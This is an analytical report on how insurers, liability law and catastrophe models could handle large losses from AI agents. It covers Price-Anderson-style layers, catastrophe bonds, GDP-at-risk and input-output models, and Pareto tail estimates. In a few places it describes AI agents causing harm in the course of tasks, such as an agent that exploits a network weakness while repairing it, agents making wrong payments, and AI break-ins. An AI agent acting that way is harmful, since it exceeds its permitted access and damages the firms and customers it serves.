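The first AI break-ins did not cause insurers to withdraw coverage. Reuters found that in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed the break-ins, cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions. This is only a mild test of how insurers would react to a serious accident, because the break-ins caused no reported damage.

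The report's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would benefit from greater demand for AI insurance. The report discloses a conflict of interest over a safety standard that AIUC maintains, but the same interest applies to the report's warning about withdrawn insurance. Other contributors work for insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the report says that listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), citing a *Financial Times* article, reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, replied that fear of legal liability was holding back larger firms.

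### What a lasting retreat might forgo

A retreat lasting decades could cost far more than a five-year halt. In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2025) simulated two economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only assists people, while in the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers and create more agents. Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045.

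A few extreme simulations raise that average. At the median growth rates, 4.6 per cent a year with agents and 2.0 per cent without, the economy with agents would be only about 1.7 times as large. In most simulations, the two economies also took 10 to 15 years to diverge clearly, so a short pause might reduce output only slightly.

The model assumes that people have solved the safety problems and that the transition costs nothing. A disaster caused by AI agents would be evidence against the first assumption, so the simulation cannot show whether retreating from agents afterwards would be a mistake. Sytsma also calculates that the safety of the economy without agents would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk, to make up for its slower growth until 2045. Preventing a large enough catastrophe could be worth that much.

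### When the company responsible cannot pay

BP could pay tens of billions of dollars after Deepwater Horizon because it was a very large company. A smaller company would have gone bankrupt and left most of its victims' losses unpaid. When the California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, it faced about $30 billion in potential wildfire liabilities. It later agreed to provide $13.5 billion for individual victims, half of it in its own shares.

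The possibility of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to prevent an accident, a difficulty that the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it owns, so its financial benefit from a precaution is:

benefit to the company = reduction in the chance of an accident × the loss or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The safeguard saves society an average of $5 million a year. A company with $20 million in assets to lose saves only $100,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. The company would need $200 million in assets to break even.

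One response is to make companies pay more for accidents they can afford. Trout and colleagues describe the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal for extra damages when a small accident could easily have become a catastrophe. An AI company could then owe far more than the clean-up cost of a break-in, which would give it a reason to prevent near misses but also to hide them. The rule would work better if companies also had to report serious incidents.

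### What insurance covers now

Since 1 January 2026, the standard general-liability form used in most of the United States has let insurers exclude generative AI. General-liability policies pay when a business injures other people or damages their property. *Agentic AI and the law* (Artzt and deVadoss) reports that most large insurers have adopted this exclusion or a broader one. The standard exclusion applies to any system that learns from data and can create content, including both a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that operates a factory.

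Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI. As of March 2026, such "silent" cover made up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers have not charged for this risk, so a firm that uses agents carelessly may pay the same premium as a careful one.

It is also unclear when cyber insurance covers losses caused by AI agents. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair weaknesses. Many policies require a security event such as a hack or unauthorised access, but if the agent exploits a weakness and exposes customers' data, there may have been no hacker and no unauthorised access at the start. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers might also refuse to treat the result as a cyber loss.

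Specialised AI insurance policies currently pay up to $50 million each, so covering $100 billion would take 2,000 of them, all paying in full. Trout and colleagues believe that cover for a single large company could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards.

Insurance can make firms less careful because somebody else pays for part of the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Excluding a risk from the policy removes this effect, but also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the firm's safeguards. Without cover, a firm has more reason to be careful if it can afford the loss, but if it can't, its victims may get nothing.

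Insurers can also encourage care. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began to analyse past malpractice claims together to find safer methods. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better monitoring equipment also contributed. Insurers could offer a similar discount to companies that restrict what their AI agents can do, but they would have to repeat their checks whenever a company changed its model.

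### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because no insurer would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of payment under today's version. Private insurers pay about the first $500 million. The owners of all US reactors then pay up to about $13 billion between them, or nearly $140 million per reactor, even if their own reactors are undamaged. The government is the third layer, but the act sets no fixed amount for it. The act limits the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for the rest.

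The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. An accident as expensive as Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimated at $156 billion, would use up both private layers and leave more than 90 per cent of the cost unpaid.

Suppose five AI companies set up similar layers, and one of them, with $5 billion in assets, causes a $20 billion accident. The next table compares that arrangement with ordinary liability and a $50 million policy.

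| Who bears the $20 billion | Ordinary liability | Layers like Price-Anderson's |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The company responsible | $5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| The other four companies | Nothing | $10.4 billion |
| Victims or the government | $14.95 billion | $6.5 billion |

The layers protect victims better, but the company responsible pays only about half as much, so it has less reason to be careful. Its competitors have more reason to watch it, because each would pay $2.6 billion for that company's mistake. An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one, and a weakness common to several models could cause losses from all of them at once.

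The act directs most liability to the reactor's operator, which simplifies claims but reduces the legal risk for the companies that design and supply the equipment. If an AI law placed all liability on the developer, a hospital or factory would have less reason to limit its agent's permissions.

### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and state cover

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants and pool their incident data. Their mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, charged lower premiums to plants that did well. Trout and colleagues propose a similar mutual for the developers of the most advanced AI. Each member would lose money if another were careless, and the members' engineers would understand the technology better than most outside insurers. But the members would also be competitors, reluctant to reveal their systems to one another,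 and they could agree on weak standards because strict ones would be expensive for all of them.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors before an accident. Investors might put $1 billion into a trust in return for high interest payments. If a specified disaster happens, the trust pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Because the money is already set aside, victims can be paid even if the company fails. But these bonds are expensive and make up only about 0.5 per cent of the cyber insurance market.

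A risky developer would have to offer higher interest on its bond, which would reward care if investors could tell which developers were risky. Investors would probably know much less than the developer, so they would need audits and tests. Once the developer has sold the bond, it also has less reason to prevent the disaster, unless it must pay part of the loss itself or offer higher interest on its next bond when its safety record worsens.

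State cover could pay for disasters too large for private insurers and reduce the chance that those insurers all withdraw at once. It could also encourage recklessness if companies received it free. Trout and colleagues describe the American terrorism insurance programme as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Nuclear operators, by contrast, have paid the government slightly more under the Price-Anderson Act than it has paid out, although no accident has yet been costly enough to reach the government's layer of cover.

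Even if the government refused to offer cover, the problem would remain, because AI companies may expect a rescue if their failure would harm the whole economy. A formal scheme would let the government charge for that protection and set conditions before an accident, such as security tests, a minimum loss that the company must bear, and higher fees for agents with access to essential systems.

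## How catastrophe models turn a scenario into a loss figure

Insurers that want to cover AI disasters, and governments that want to set the layers of a compensation scheme, have to estimate losses from events that have never happened. They can use a catastrophe model, which starts with a described event and calculates the loss from data on who is exposed and how badly they would be hit. Such models are well established for storms and earthquakes. Verisk (2026), which sells them, estimates that natural catastrophes cause an average of $171 billion a year in insured property losses worldwide. Much of the data needed to model losses from AI agents does not exist.

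### From the event to the insured loss

Suppose an attack stops a company that processes card payments for shops. With invented figures, a modeller would go through these steps:

1. Describe the event: card payments stop for three days.
2. Count who is exposed: 200,000 shops, each with average sales of $5,000 a day.
3. Estimate how badly each is hit: the shops lose 30 per cent of their sales, because the other customers pay cash or come back later.
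4. Multiply to find the direct loss: 200,000 × $5,000 × 30% × 3 days = $900 million.
5. Apply the insurance terms: a quarter of the shops have cover, which excludes the first day, so insurers pay for two days at 50,000 shops, or $150 million.
6. Estimate the effect on the rest of the economy, including wholesalers, banks and shoppers.

The third step is often the hardest. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but some customers needed days to recover. CyberCube therefore lets users of its cyber model enter the supplier's and the customer's downtime separately.

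An insurer repeats the calculation for many possible events and gives each a probability. It then uses the results to calculate the average loss per year and the loss to expect once in 100 or 200 years. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) describes one such study, which used 23 cyber scenarios. The estimated insured loss was $14.6 billion for a one-in-100-year event and just over $16 billion for a one-in-200-year event. A long outage at a leading cloud provider was estimated to cost insurers $14.3 billion.

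### The Lloyd's payments scenario

The best-known estimate for a failure of the payment system is far larger because it measures lost GDP instead of insurance claims. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which also worked on *Business Blackout*, modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. They estimated a global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan.

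The $3.5 trillion is the average loss across three versions of the attack, weighted by probability. Lloyd's gives the losses for the mildest and most extreme versions, and the average implies a loss of about $9 trillion for the middle one.

| Version | Five-year loss of world GDP | Stated probability | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | $73 billion |
| Severe | about $9 trillion | 0.50% | about $45 billion |
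| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | $19 billion |
| Any of the three | $3.5 trillion on average | 3.94% | about $140 billion |

The mildest version accounts for 84 per cent of the total probability, so if such an attack happened, the most likely loss on these figures would be $2.2 trillion.

Lloyd's is inconsistent about whether its probabilities cover one year or five. It describes 3.32 per cent as the chance of a major attack within five years, but also calls this a one-in-30-year event. An event that happens once in 30 years on average has a 3.3 per cent chance of happening each year, or about 16 per cent over five years. The glossary on Lloyd's methodology page also defines the expected loss, here $140 billion, as an "average annual loss". If the probabilities are annual, the chance of an attack within five years is about 18 per cent instead of 4 per cent, and the expected loss is $140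 billion a year instead of $28 billion.

Insurers would pay only a small part of the $3.5 trillion. Lloyd's put worldwide premiums for cyber insurance at just over $9 billion in 2022. Moody's, which sells cyber risk models, claims that 80 per cent of the economic losses from cyber events are uninsured. If insurers covered the other 20 per cent of this loss, they would pay $700 billion, almost 80 years of premiums at the 2022 level. Their actual share would have to be much smaller than that, and much of the lost GDP would fall on firms whose policies do not cover a general slowdown.

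Lloyd's does not appear to have revised the payments scenario since 2023, but it has published others in the same series. Lloyd's (2024) estimated that a pandemic would cost $13.6 trillion, nearly four times as much as the payments attack. The mildest pandemic it modelled would cost $7.3 trillion and reduce world GDP by 1.1 per cent. By the same measure, the $3.5 trillion loss from the payments attack is about 0.5 per cent.

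### How to compute GDP at risk

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2018 Methodology* (2018) sets out the calculation for an earlier project on 22 threats to 279 cities. Lloyd's describes the model behind its own scenarios in similar terms. The modeller needs a forecast of GDP without the event, the initial shock to GDP, and the share of that shock from which the economy has recovered in each later year:

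loss in the first year = GDP × initial shock

loss in each of the next four years = first-year loss × (1 − share recovered by then)

GDP at risk = the sum of the five yearly losses

Suppose an attack lowers US output by 2 per cent in the first year, which is $600 billion in a $30 trillion economy. The country recovers half of the lost output by the second year, three-quarters by the third, 90 per cent by the fourth and all of it by the fifth. The yearly losses are $600 billion, $300 billion, $150 billion, $60 billion and zero, which add up to about $1.1 trillion.

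These inputs are invented, but they produce the same US loss as the Lloyd's scenario. Two per cent of a year's output is about a week of the country's production, so a three-day payment system failure would have to do lasting damage to confidence or credit to cause a loss that large.

The 2018 method takes the size of the shock from a table, according to how vulnerable each city is to the threat. A second table gives the pace of recovery, based on a grade for the city's resilience. The grade combines the vulnerability of the city's population, its capacity to cope with disasters and its financial strength. Each city has one grade for all 22 threats, which the centre acknowledges as a shortcoming. Good roads, for instance, may help a city rebuild after a flood but will not help its banks reconstruct corrupted accounts.

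The calculation also stops after five years. The centre notes that some places never fully recover from a catastrophe, so a loss like Chernobyl's would continue long after the five years the model covers.

### Input-output models

GDP at risk gives a total for a whole economy but does not show how the loss travels from one industry to another. Economists often trace that path with an input-output model, a method developed by Wassily Leontief. It starts from a table of what each industry buys from the others to produce a dollar's worth of goods. The central equation is:

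x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here d is final demand, what households, governments and other final buyers purchase from each industry. A is the table of purchases between industries, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), and x is the total output each industry must produce.

Take an economy with two industries, manufacturing and services:

A = [0.2 0.3; 0.1 0.2]

In the first column, manufacturers spend 20 cents on manufactured goods and 10 cents on services for each dollar of output. In the second, service firms spend 30 cents on manufactured goods and 20 cents on services.

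Now suppose that a payment failure prevents $10 billion of purchases of manufactured goods. Manufacturers cut production by $10 billion, so they buy $2 billion less from one another and $1 billion less from service firms. Those suppliers then reduce their own purchases, which removes another $1.1 billion of output, and each further round is smaller. The equation adds up all the rounds at once:

(I − A)⁻¹ = [1.311 0.492; 0.164 1.311]

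fall in manufacturing output = 1.311 × $10 billion = $13.11 billion

fall in services output = 0.164 × $10 billion = $1.64 billion

The total is about $14.75 billion, but this is gross output, which counts the same materials more than once. To convert the loss into GDP, an economist keeps only what each industry adds to the materials and services it buys. That is 70 cents per dollar in manufacturing and 50 cents in services:

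0.7 × $13.11 billion + 0.5 × $1.64 billion = $10 billion

GDP therefore falls by the $10 billion that buyers did not spend. Reporting a loss of $14.75 billion would overstate the damage by 47.5%.

The basic model assumes that firms always need the same inputs in the same proportions, but a factory may find another supplier, and customers may delay their purchases until the payment system works again. The model also cannot show a recovery, because it does not represent time.

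It also counts only the losses that pass from a firm to its suppliers when the firm sells less. This fits the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, when parts makers lost their main customer, but it fits NotPetya poorly, where Crosignani and colleagues found large losses among the infected companies' customers and no significant loss among their suppliers.

### Network contagion models

A network contagion model represents individual firms or banks and the links between them, and simulates how a failure spreads step by step. This lets the modeller include details that an industry table leaves out. Chips may make up only 1 per cent of a car's cost, for example, but the factory stops without them. Another factory with three suppliers for each part might keep working until all three suppliers of one part fail.

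Mapping the links between companies takes a lot of work. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (2014) mapped the trading relationships of the world's largest companies and the software providers they shared, using Oracle as the example.

The simplest version of contagion needs only two numbers. One is how many firms fail at the start, and the other is how many further failures each failed firm causes on average:

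total failures = initial failures ÷ (1 − further failures per failed firm)

If 100 firms fail at first and each failure causes an average of 0.45 more, the total is 100 / (1 − 0.45), or about 182 failures. This formula works only when each failure causes fewer than one other on average. Above one, failures keep multiplying until no firms are left that can fail.

### What happens when one input doubles

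None of these inputs is known exactly, so a modeller should test how much the result changes when one of them changes. The table shows the result of doubling one input in each of the examples above and leaving the rest unchanged.

| Result | Input doubled | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's expected loss | Chance of the extreme version, from 0.12% to 0.24% | $140 billion | about $160 billion | × 1.1 |
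| Input-output: lost gross output | Services that manufacturers buy per dollar, from 10 to 20 cents | $14.75 billion | $17.2 billion | × 1.2 |
| Payment failure: direct loss | Days, from 3 to 6 | $900 million | $1.8 billion | × 2 |
| US GDP at risk | Initial shock, from 2% to 4% | $1.1 trillion | $2.2 trillion | × 2 |
| Payment failure: insured loss | Days, from 3 to 6 | $150 million | $375 million | × 2.5 |
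| Contagion: firms that fail | Further failures per failed firm, from 0.45 to 0.9 | 182 | 1,000 | × 5.5 |

The insured loss more than doubles because the policies exclude only the first day of a failure, however long it lasts. The loss is by far most sensitive to contagion, since each extra failure causes more failures.

The speed of recovery affects the loss about as much as the initial shock does. If the United States made only half the assumed recovery in each year, its GDP at risk would rise from $1.1 trillion to $2.1 trillion. According to FXStreet (2020), the Cambridge centre's early estimates of the five-year loss from COVID-19 ranged from $3.3 trillion if economies recovered rapidly to $82.4 trillion if they fell into a depression. The centre published these estimates after the pandemic had begun, so the range did not include any uncertainty about whether the event would happen.

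### Missing data on AI agents

A modeller who replaced the payment attack with a failure of AI agents would struggle with the second step, counting who is exposed. *Machine State of Mind* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), CyberCube's framework for AI losses, explains that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. A bank that uses it to correct spelling could look the same as one that uses it to approve loans. Insurers can send questionnaires, but companies change their use of AI so quickly that the answers soon go out of date.

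Each firm's loss depends on what it allows its agent to do. Suppose 20,000 firms use a faulty agent, and each firm loses $500 if the agent can only draft emails or $500,000 if it can also make payments. The total loss is about $110 million if 1 per cent of the firms allow payments and about $210 million if 2 per cent do. An outside scan might not distinguish between these two cases.

The least certain input is how likely the failures are to happen together. Consider an insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million claim. The average cost is $100 million a year whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, the one-in-100-year loss is about $180 million. If one shared AI model causes them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

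Actuaries have formulas for the cases in between, but *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) points out that there is no record of AI catastrophes to use in estimating the strength of the connection. The paper recommends estimating it from cloud outages, failures in shared software and faulty releases of AI models. Those records are useful for modeling an AI service that stops working, but less so for modeling agents that influence one another. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than fifty people in the world study how agents influence one another full-time.

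Hurricane damage also rises with wind speed, which modellers can measure, but a faulty AI model has no equivalent physical measure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that hurricanes start outside the insured economy and that their severity depends on measurable intensity, whereas a failure at a major AI provider spreads by a different mechanism.

Estimates can be useful even when data are scarce. Trout and colleagues write that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little experience of accidents, and attribute this partly to on-site inspections and dedicated engineers. Inspection would be harder for an insurer covering AI, which would have to inspect thousands of firms that may change their AI agents every few months, whereas reactor designs change slowly and an inspector can visit every plant.

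### AI catastrophe models so far

No insurer, modelling company or university appears to have published a full catastrophe model for AI agents, with probabilities and an economic loss. The closest attempt is *Machine State of Mind*, which CyberCube (2026) released on 1 September 2026. It divides AI losses into six families:

- legal claims over how a model was built or what it produces, such as copyright cases;
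- wrong information that a person then acts on;
- bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself;
- physical damage;
- attacks that use AI or exploit its weaknesses;
- failures in the supply of AI, such as an outage of a widely used model.

Laux and colleagues place the Hugging Face break-in in the category of bad decisions. An insurer can use the framework's categories to check which policies it might have to pay out on, but the framework contains no modelled losses.

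CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) also considers how more capable AI could affect the company's existing model of cyber catastrophes. The model has a "high" setting for periods when attacks become easier or attackers less cautious, and the paper suggests that both conditions may now apply. CyberCube estimates a one in four chance that claims in a given year will exceed plans by 10 per cent of premiums, and a one in ten chance that the excess will reach 20 per cent. It gives a low single-digit percentage chance to an excess of 30 per cent, which it says American insurers experienced in 2019. On $10 billion of premiums, that excess would be $3 billion, enough for a bad year for insurers but not an economic disaster.

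Specialists disagree about whether AI needs a new kind of model. Members of the cyber team at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued that AI alone does not create the single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. They expect AI to make cyber events more frequent and severe, which a modeller could represent by raising those inputs in an existing model. This approach is reasonable for an outage, because a shop loses the same sales whether a criminal or an AI agent stopped its card payments. It is less convincing for an agent that keeps running and makes wrong payments, because a model of downtime would record no event.

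Lloyd's insurers have so far relied mainly on opinion to assess possible AI losses. The market had no claims data, so in mid-2025 their trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association, surveyed underwriters. The underwriters' greatest concern was bad advice or service to clients, according to *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026). In late 2025 Lloyd's began work on four new cyber disaster scenarios, partly to reflect changes in the risks.

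Trout and colleagues want Moody's, Verisk and the Cambridge centre to start modelling AI catastrophes and to estimate the one-in-100-year or one-in-250-year loss for each scenario. They also want the modellers to map which agents depend on the same AI models, cloud providers and data sources. Without that map, an estimate of the one-in-250-year loss would depend largely on a guess about how many agents would fail together.

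## What the statistics of past losses say about the largest ones

Statisticians can also use the sizes of past losses to estimate how often larger ones should occur, without describing any particular event. They don't have to guess how AI agents might fail together, but the method works only if the largest losses follow the same pattern as the smaller ones.

Many kinds of loss have a heavy tail, which means that rare, very large events make up much of the total. For example, the largest of 1,000 cyber losses may cost more than the other 999 together, whereas the tallest of 1,000 people adds almost nothing to their combined height.

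### The Pareto law

The standard formula for a heavy tail is the Pareto law:

P(L > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

The left side is the probability that a loss L exceeds x, m is the smallest loss counted, and the exponent α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is 5 times rarer if α is 0.7 and 32 times rarer if α is 1.5.

Suppose one event a year, on average, costs more than $1 billion. At α = 0.7, 4 per cent of these events exceed $100 billion, or one every 25 years. At α = 1.5, only 0.1 per cent do, or one every 1,000 years. Smaller losses make the two exponents much harder to tell apart, because a loss above $2 billion would occur every 1.6 years at α = 0.7 and every 2.8 years at α = 1.5.

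*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the average loss as m × α/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. At α = 1.5, that is $3 billion. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. At α = 0.7, for example, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are a fifth as common as those between $1 billion and $10 billion but ten times as large, so they add twice as much to the total. The contribution doubles again for losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and for every tenfold range above that.

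The average of any real list of losses is finite, but when α is low it tends to rise as the list grows. At α = 0.7, the largest of 10 losses is typically around $27 billion and the largest of 100 around $720 billion. A longer record can therefore make a danger look worse even if the danger itself has not changed.

A low exponent also undermines insurance. Suppose ten insurers each cover one independent risk and agree to share all ten equally. At α = 1.5, sharing cuts each insurer's chance of a very large loss to about a third. At α = 0.7, it roughly doubles that chance, because a tenth of another insurer's loss can still be ruinous. Trout and colleagues warn that losses from AI agents could develop a tail this heavy if companies make little effort to control the worst risks.

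### Measured exponents

A common way to measure α is Hill's estimator, which uses only losses above a chosen threshold:

α = 1 ÷ average of ln(loss ÷ threshold)

With a threshold of $1 billion and losses of $1.2, $1.6, $2.5, $5 and $30 billion, α is 0.76 and the estimated average loss is infinite. Without the $30 billion loss, α is 1.26 and the estimated average is about $5 billion.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 nuclear power accidents from published sources. The costs included property, clean-up, lost output, fines and $6 million for each death. They fitted the Pareto law to the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, and found an exponent of about 0.55. After Three Mile Island, the median cost fell by a factor of 3.5, but the tail became heavier. The published version (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) put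 the exponent at 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events, so the result depends heavily on two disputed totals.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) covers 956 data breaches from 2000 to 2008, mostly in the United States, and measures their size by the number of identities stolen. For breaches above about 70,000 identities, the tail exponent was 0.7 ± 0.1. It was similar for companies, universities, governments and medical institutions.

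Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, studied the financial losses from cyber events in a database of companies' operational losses. They separated everyday losses from extreme ones and modelled the extremes with a generalised form of the Pareto law. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the exponent as 0.6 to 0.7. It also lists low exponents outside technology, including 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

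*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compared three databases and found tail exponents below 1 in most cases. The tail was lighter for financial losses than for the number of stolen records. In one database, the median malicious incident cost $150,000 and the average was nearly $18 million.

The most recent study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), covers events that hit several organisations at once, which are closer to what insurers fear from AI. It uses an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and identifies more than 150 such events. Insurance payments don't show the full loss, so the study ranks events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. It reports an exponent of 1.74 for a related formula, which corresponds to α = 0.74 here.

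| Study | What it measured | α | A tenfold larger event is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues | Cost of 59 nuclear accidents after 1980 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities stolen in data breaches | 0.7 | 5 |
| Eling and Wirfs | Cost of cyber events | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 to 5 |
| Eling and colleagues | Cost and stolen records in three databases | Below 1 in most cases | Less than 10 in most cases |
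| Henderson and colleagues | Victims of events that hit several organisations | 0.74 | 5.5 |

Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, the attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit, would cost $200 billion and happen about once every 206 years. Both estimates are uncertain, and the standard deviation of the waiting time is 621 years, about three times the estimate.

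The 206-year figure is also an average of the waiting times in 10,000 resamples of the data, which makes the danger look smaller. If half the resamples gave 50 years and half gave 1,000, the average wait would be 525 years, but the average yearly chance would be about 1 per cent, or once in 95 years. The $200 billion figure is based on a cost of $2 billion for MOVEit, which the researchers got by rounding up the $1.7 billion listed in their source for the CrowdStrike outage. Using Parametrix's $5.4 billion for that outage would raise the $200 billion to $540 billion.

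Counts of victims or stolen identities are also an imperfect measure of financial loss. If a breach ten times as large costs only five times as much, an exponent of 0.7 for identities becomes 1.0 for money. At least one study, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), found that the average cyber loss is finite rather than infinite, a condition it calls necessary for insurability.

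### Why the exponents may be wrong

Small losses often go unreported, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose 1,000 losses exceed $1 million and 100 of them exceed $10 million, so that α is 1. If two-thirds of the 900 smaller losses never become public, the record contains 400 losses, and a quarter of them exceed $10 million. An analyst would then calculate an α of 0.6.

A University of Sussex news article on the nuclear research calls the industry's public data "flawed and woefully incomplete". In the largest cyber database that Eling and colleagues used, only about 5 per cent of incidents had a known financial loss. Incidents took an average of 182 days to be noticed and another 836 days to enter the database. To check whether firms had been hiding smaller cases, the researchers compared incidents just before and after American states made disclosure compulsory. They found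 no clear change, although the test covered only breaches of personal data.

Raising the threshold removes the small losses that firms report unreliably, but it also leaves fewer losses to analyse. Analysts often apply Hill's estimator to the largest 1 to 5 per cent of losses, which is only 10 to 50 losses from a list of 1,000.

Another objection is that no loss can be infinite in a finite economy. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that models with an infinite average often fit the data better. An analyst can impose a maximum loss, but at a low α the average loss then depends largely on the maximum chosen. The table gives the average loss when the smallest loss counted is $1 billion.

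| Largest possible loss | Average at α = 0.7 | Average at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $1 trillion | $16 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $30 trillion, a year of US output | $49 billion | $3.0 billion |

Wheatley and colleagues' 2015 estimate of the average yearly loss from nuclear accidents depended on the largest loss they assumed was possible. It was $1.5 billion if no accident could cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the maximum was ten times higher.

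The largest events may also result from a different process than the rest. Wheatley and colleagues found that Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym (a Soviet accident) released much more radiation than the pattern of smaller releases predicts. They suggest that beyond a certain size a cascade of failures makes an accident uncontrollable, and call such events "dragon-kings". The evidence for outliers in cost is weaker, because chance alone would produce them about one time in ten. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the biggest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings, but notes that its tests lose power when applied to the 20 largest events.

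The largest losses could be rarer than the Pareto law predicts. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins faster. People also act to limit a disaster in progress. During NotPetya, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers as news of the attack spread.

### Whether software losses are a guide to AI agents

An AI agent that damages companies' systems would affect many of the same firms as earlier software failures, and those firms would recover with the same backups and manual work. Past losses are therefore relevant to estimating how much each firm would lose.

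The sizes of the victims may also explain part of the heavy tail. Maillart and Sornette note that the number of organisations above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, while the largest thefts grow somewhat faster than the organisation, as its size to the power of 1.3. Together, these patterns imply an exponent of about 1/1.3, or 0.77, close to the measured 0.7. AI agents would not change how large organisations are. The exponent also stayed stable while the yearly number of breaches rose steeply, and Eling and colleagues found no significant increase in the severity of cyber losses over two decades of changing technology.

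This reasoning applies best to an agent that harms one organisation at a time. If thousands of firms use the same faulty model, the total loss depends on the number of firms using it, and earlier breaches contain little information about that number. Standard estimates of α also treat losses as independent, so an analyst who entered 5,000 claims from one faulty model as separate events would badly misjudge the risk.

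The frequency of past accidents is even harder to apply to AI. The rate of nuclear incidents rose from 0.55 a year before Three Mile Island to 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, then fell to about 2, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012). A forecast based on the first rate would have been too low by a factor of more than six for the second period, even though nuclear technology changed much more slowly than AI. AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years, and their abilities and permissions have changed throughout.

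*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, uses cyber records as a guide to the size of losses but not to how often agents will cause them. The cyber studies justify testing an insurer or a compensation scheme against an α of 0.7, but they don't show how many accidents AI will cause each year.

### What can be learned from no very large loss so far

No AI agent is publicly known to have caused a direct loss of more than $1 billion. If such events arrive independently at a constant yearly rate, the chance of seeing none in n years is:

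P(no events) = e^(−rate × n)

The chance of seeing no losses in n years is 5 per cent when the rate is about 3/n a year. Any higher rate would make a record without losses even less likely, so statisticians take 3/n as the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Three years without a billion-dollar loss are therefore consistent with a rate of up to one a year. Lowering the limit to one in 100 years would take 300 years without such a loss. The true rate could be well below the limit, even close to zero.

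The rule also assumes that every year offers the same opportunity for an accident. On the index that Trout and colleagues compiled, AI use grew about 19-fold between 2023 and 2025. If it grew by the same factor each year, those three years contained about 1.3 years of use at the 2025 level. The upper limit at that level is then 2.3 events a year instead of one. Another year without an event, at four times the 2025 level of use, would lower that limit to about 0.6. The index mostly covers chatbots, so it is only a rough measure of agent use.

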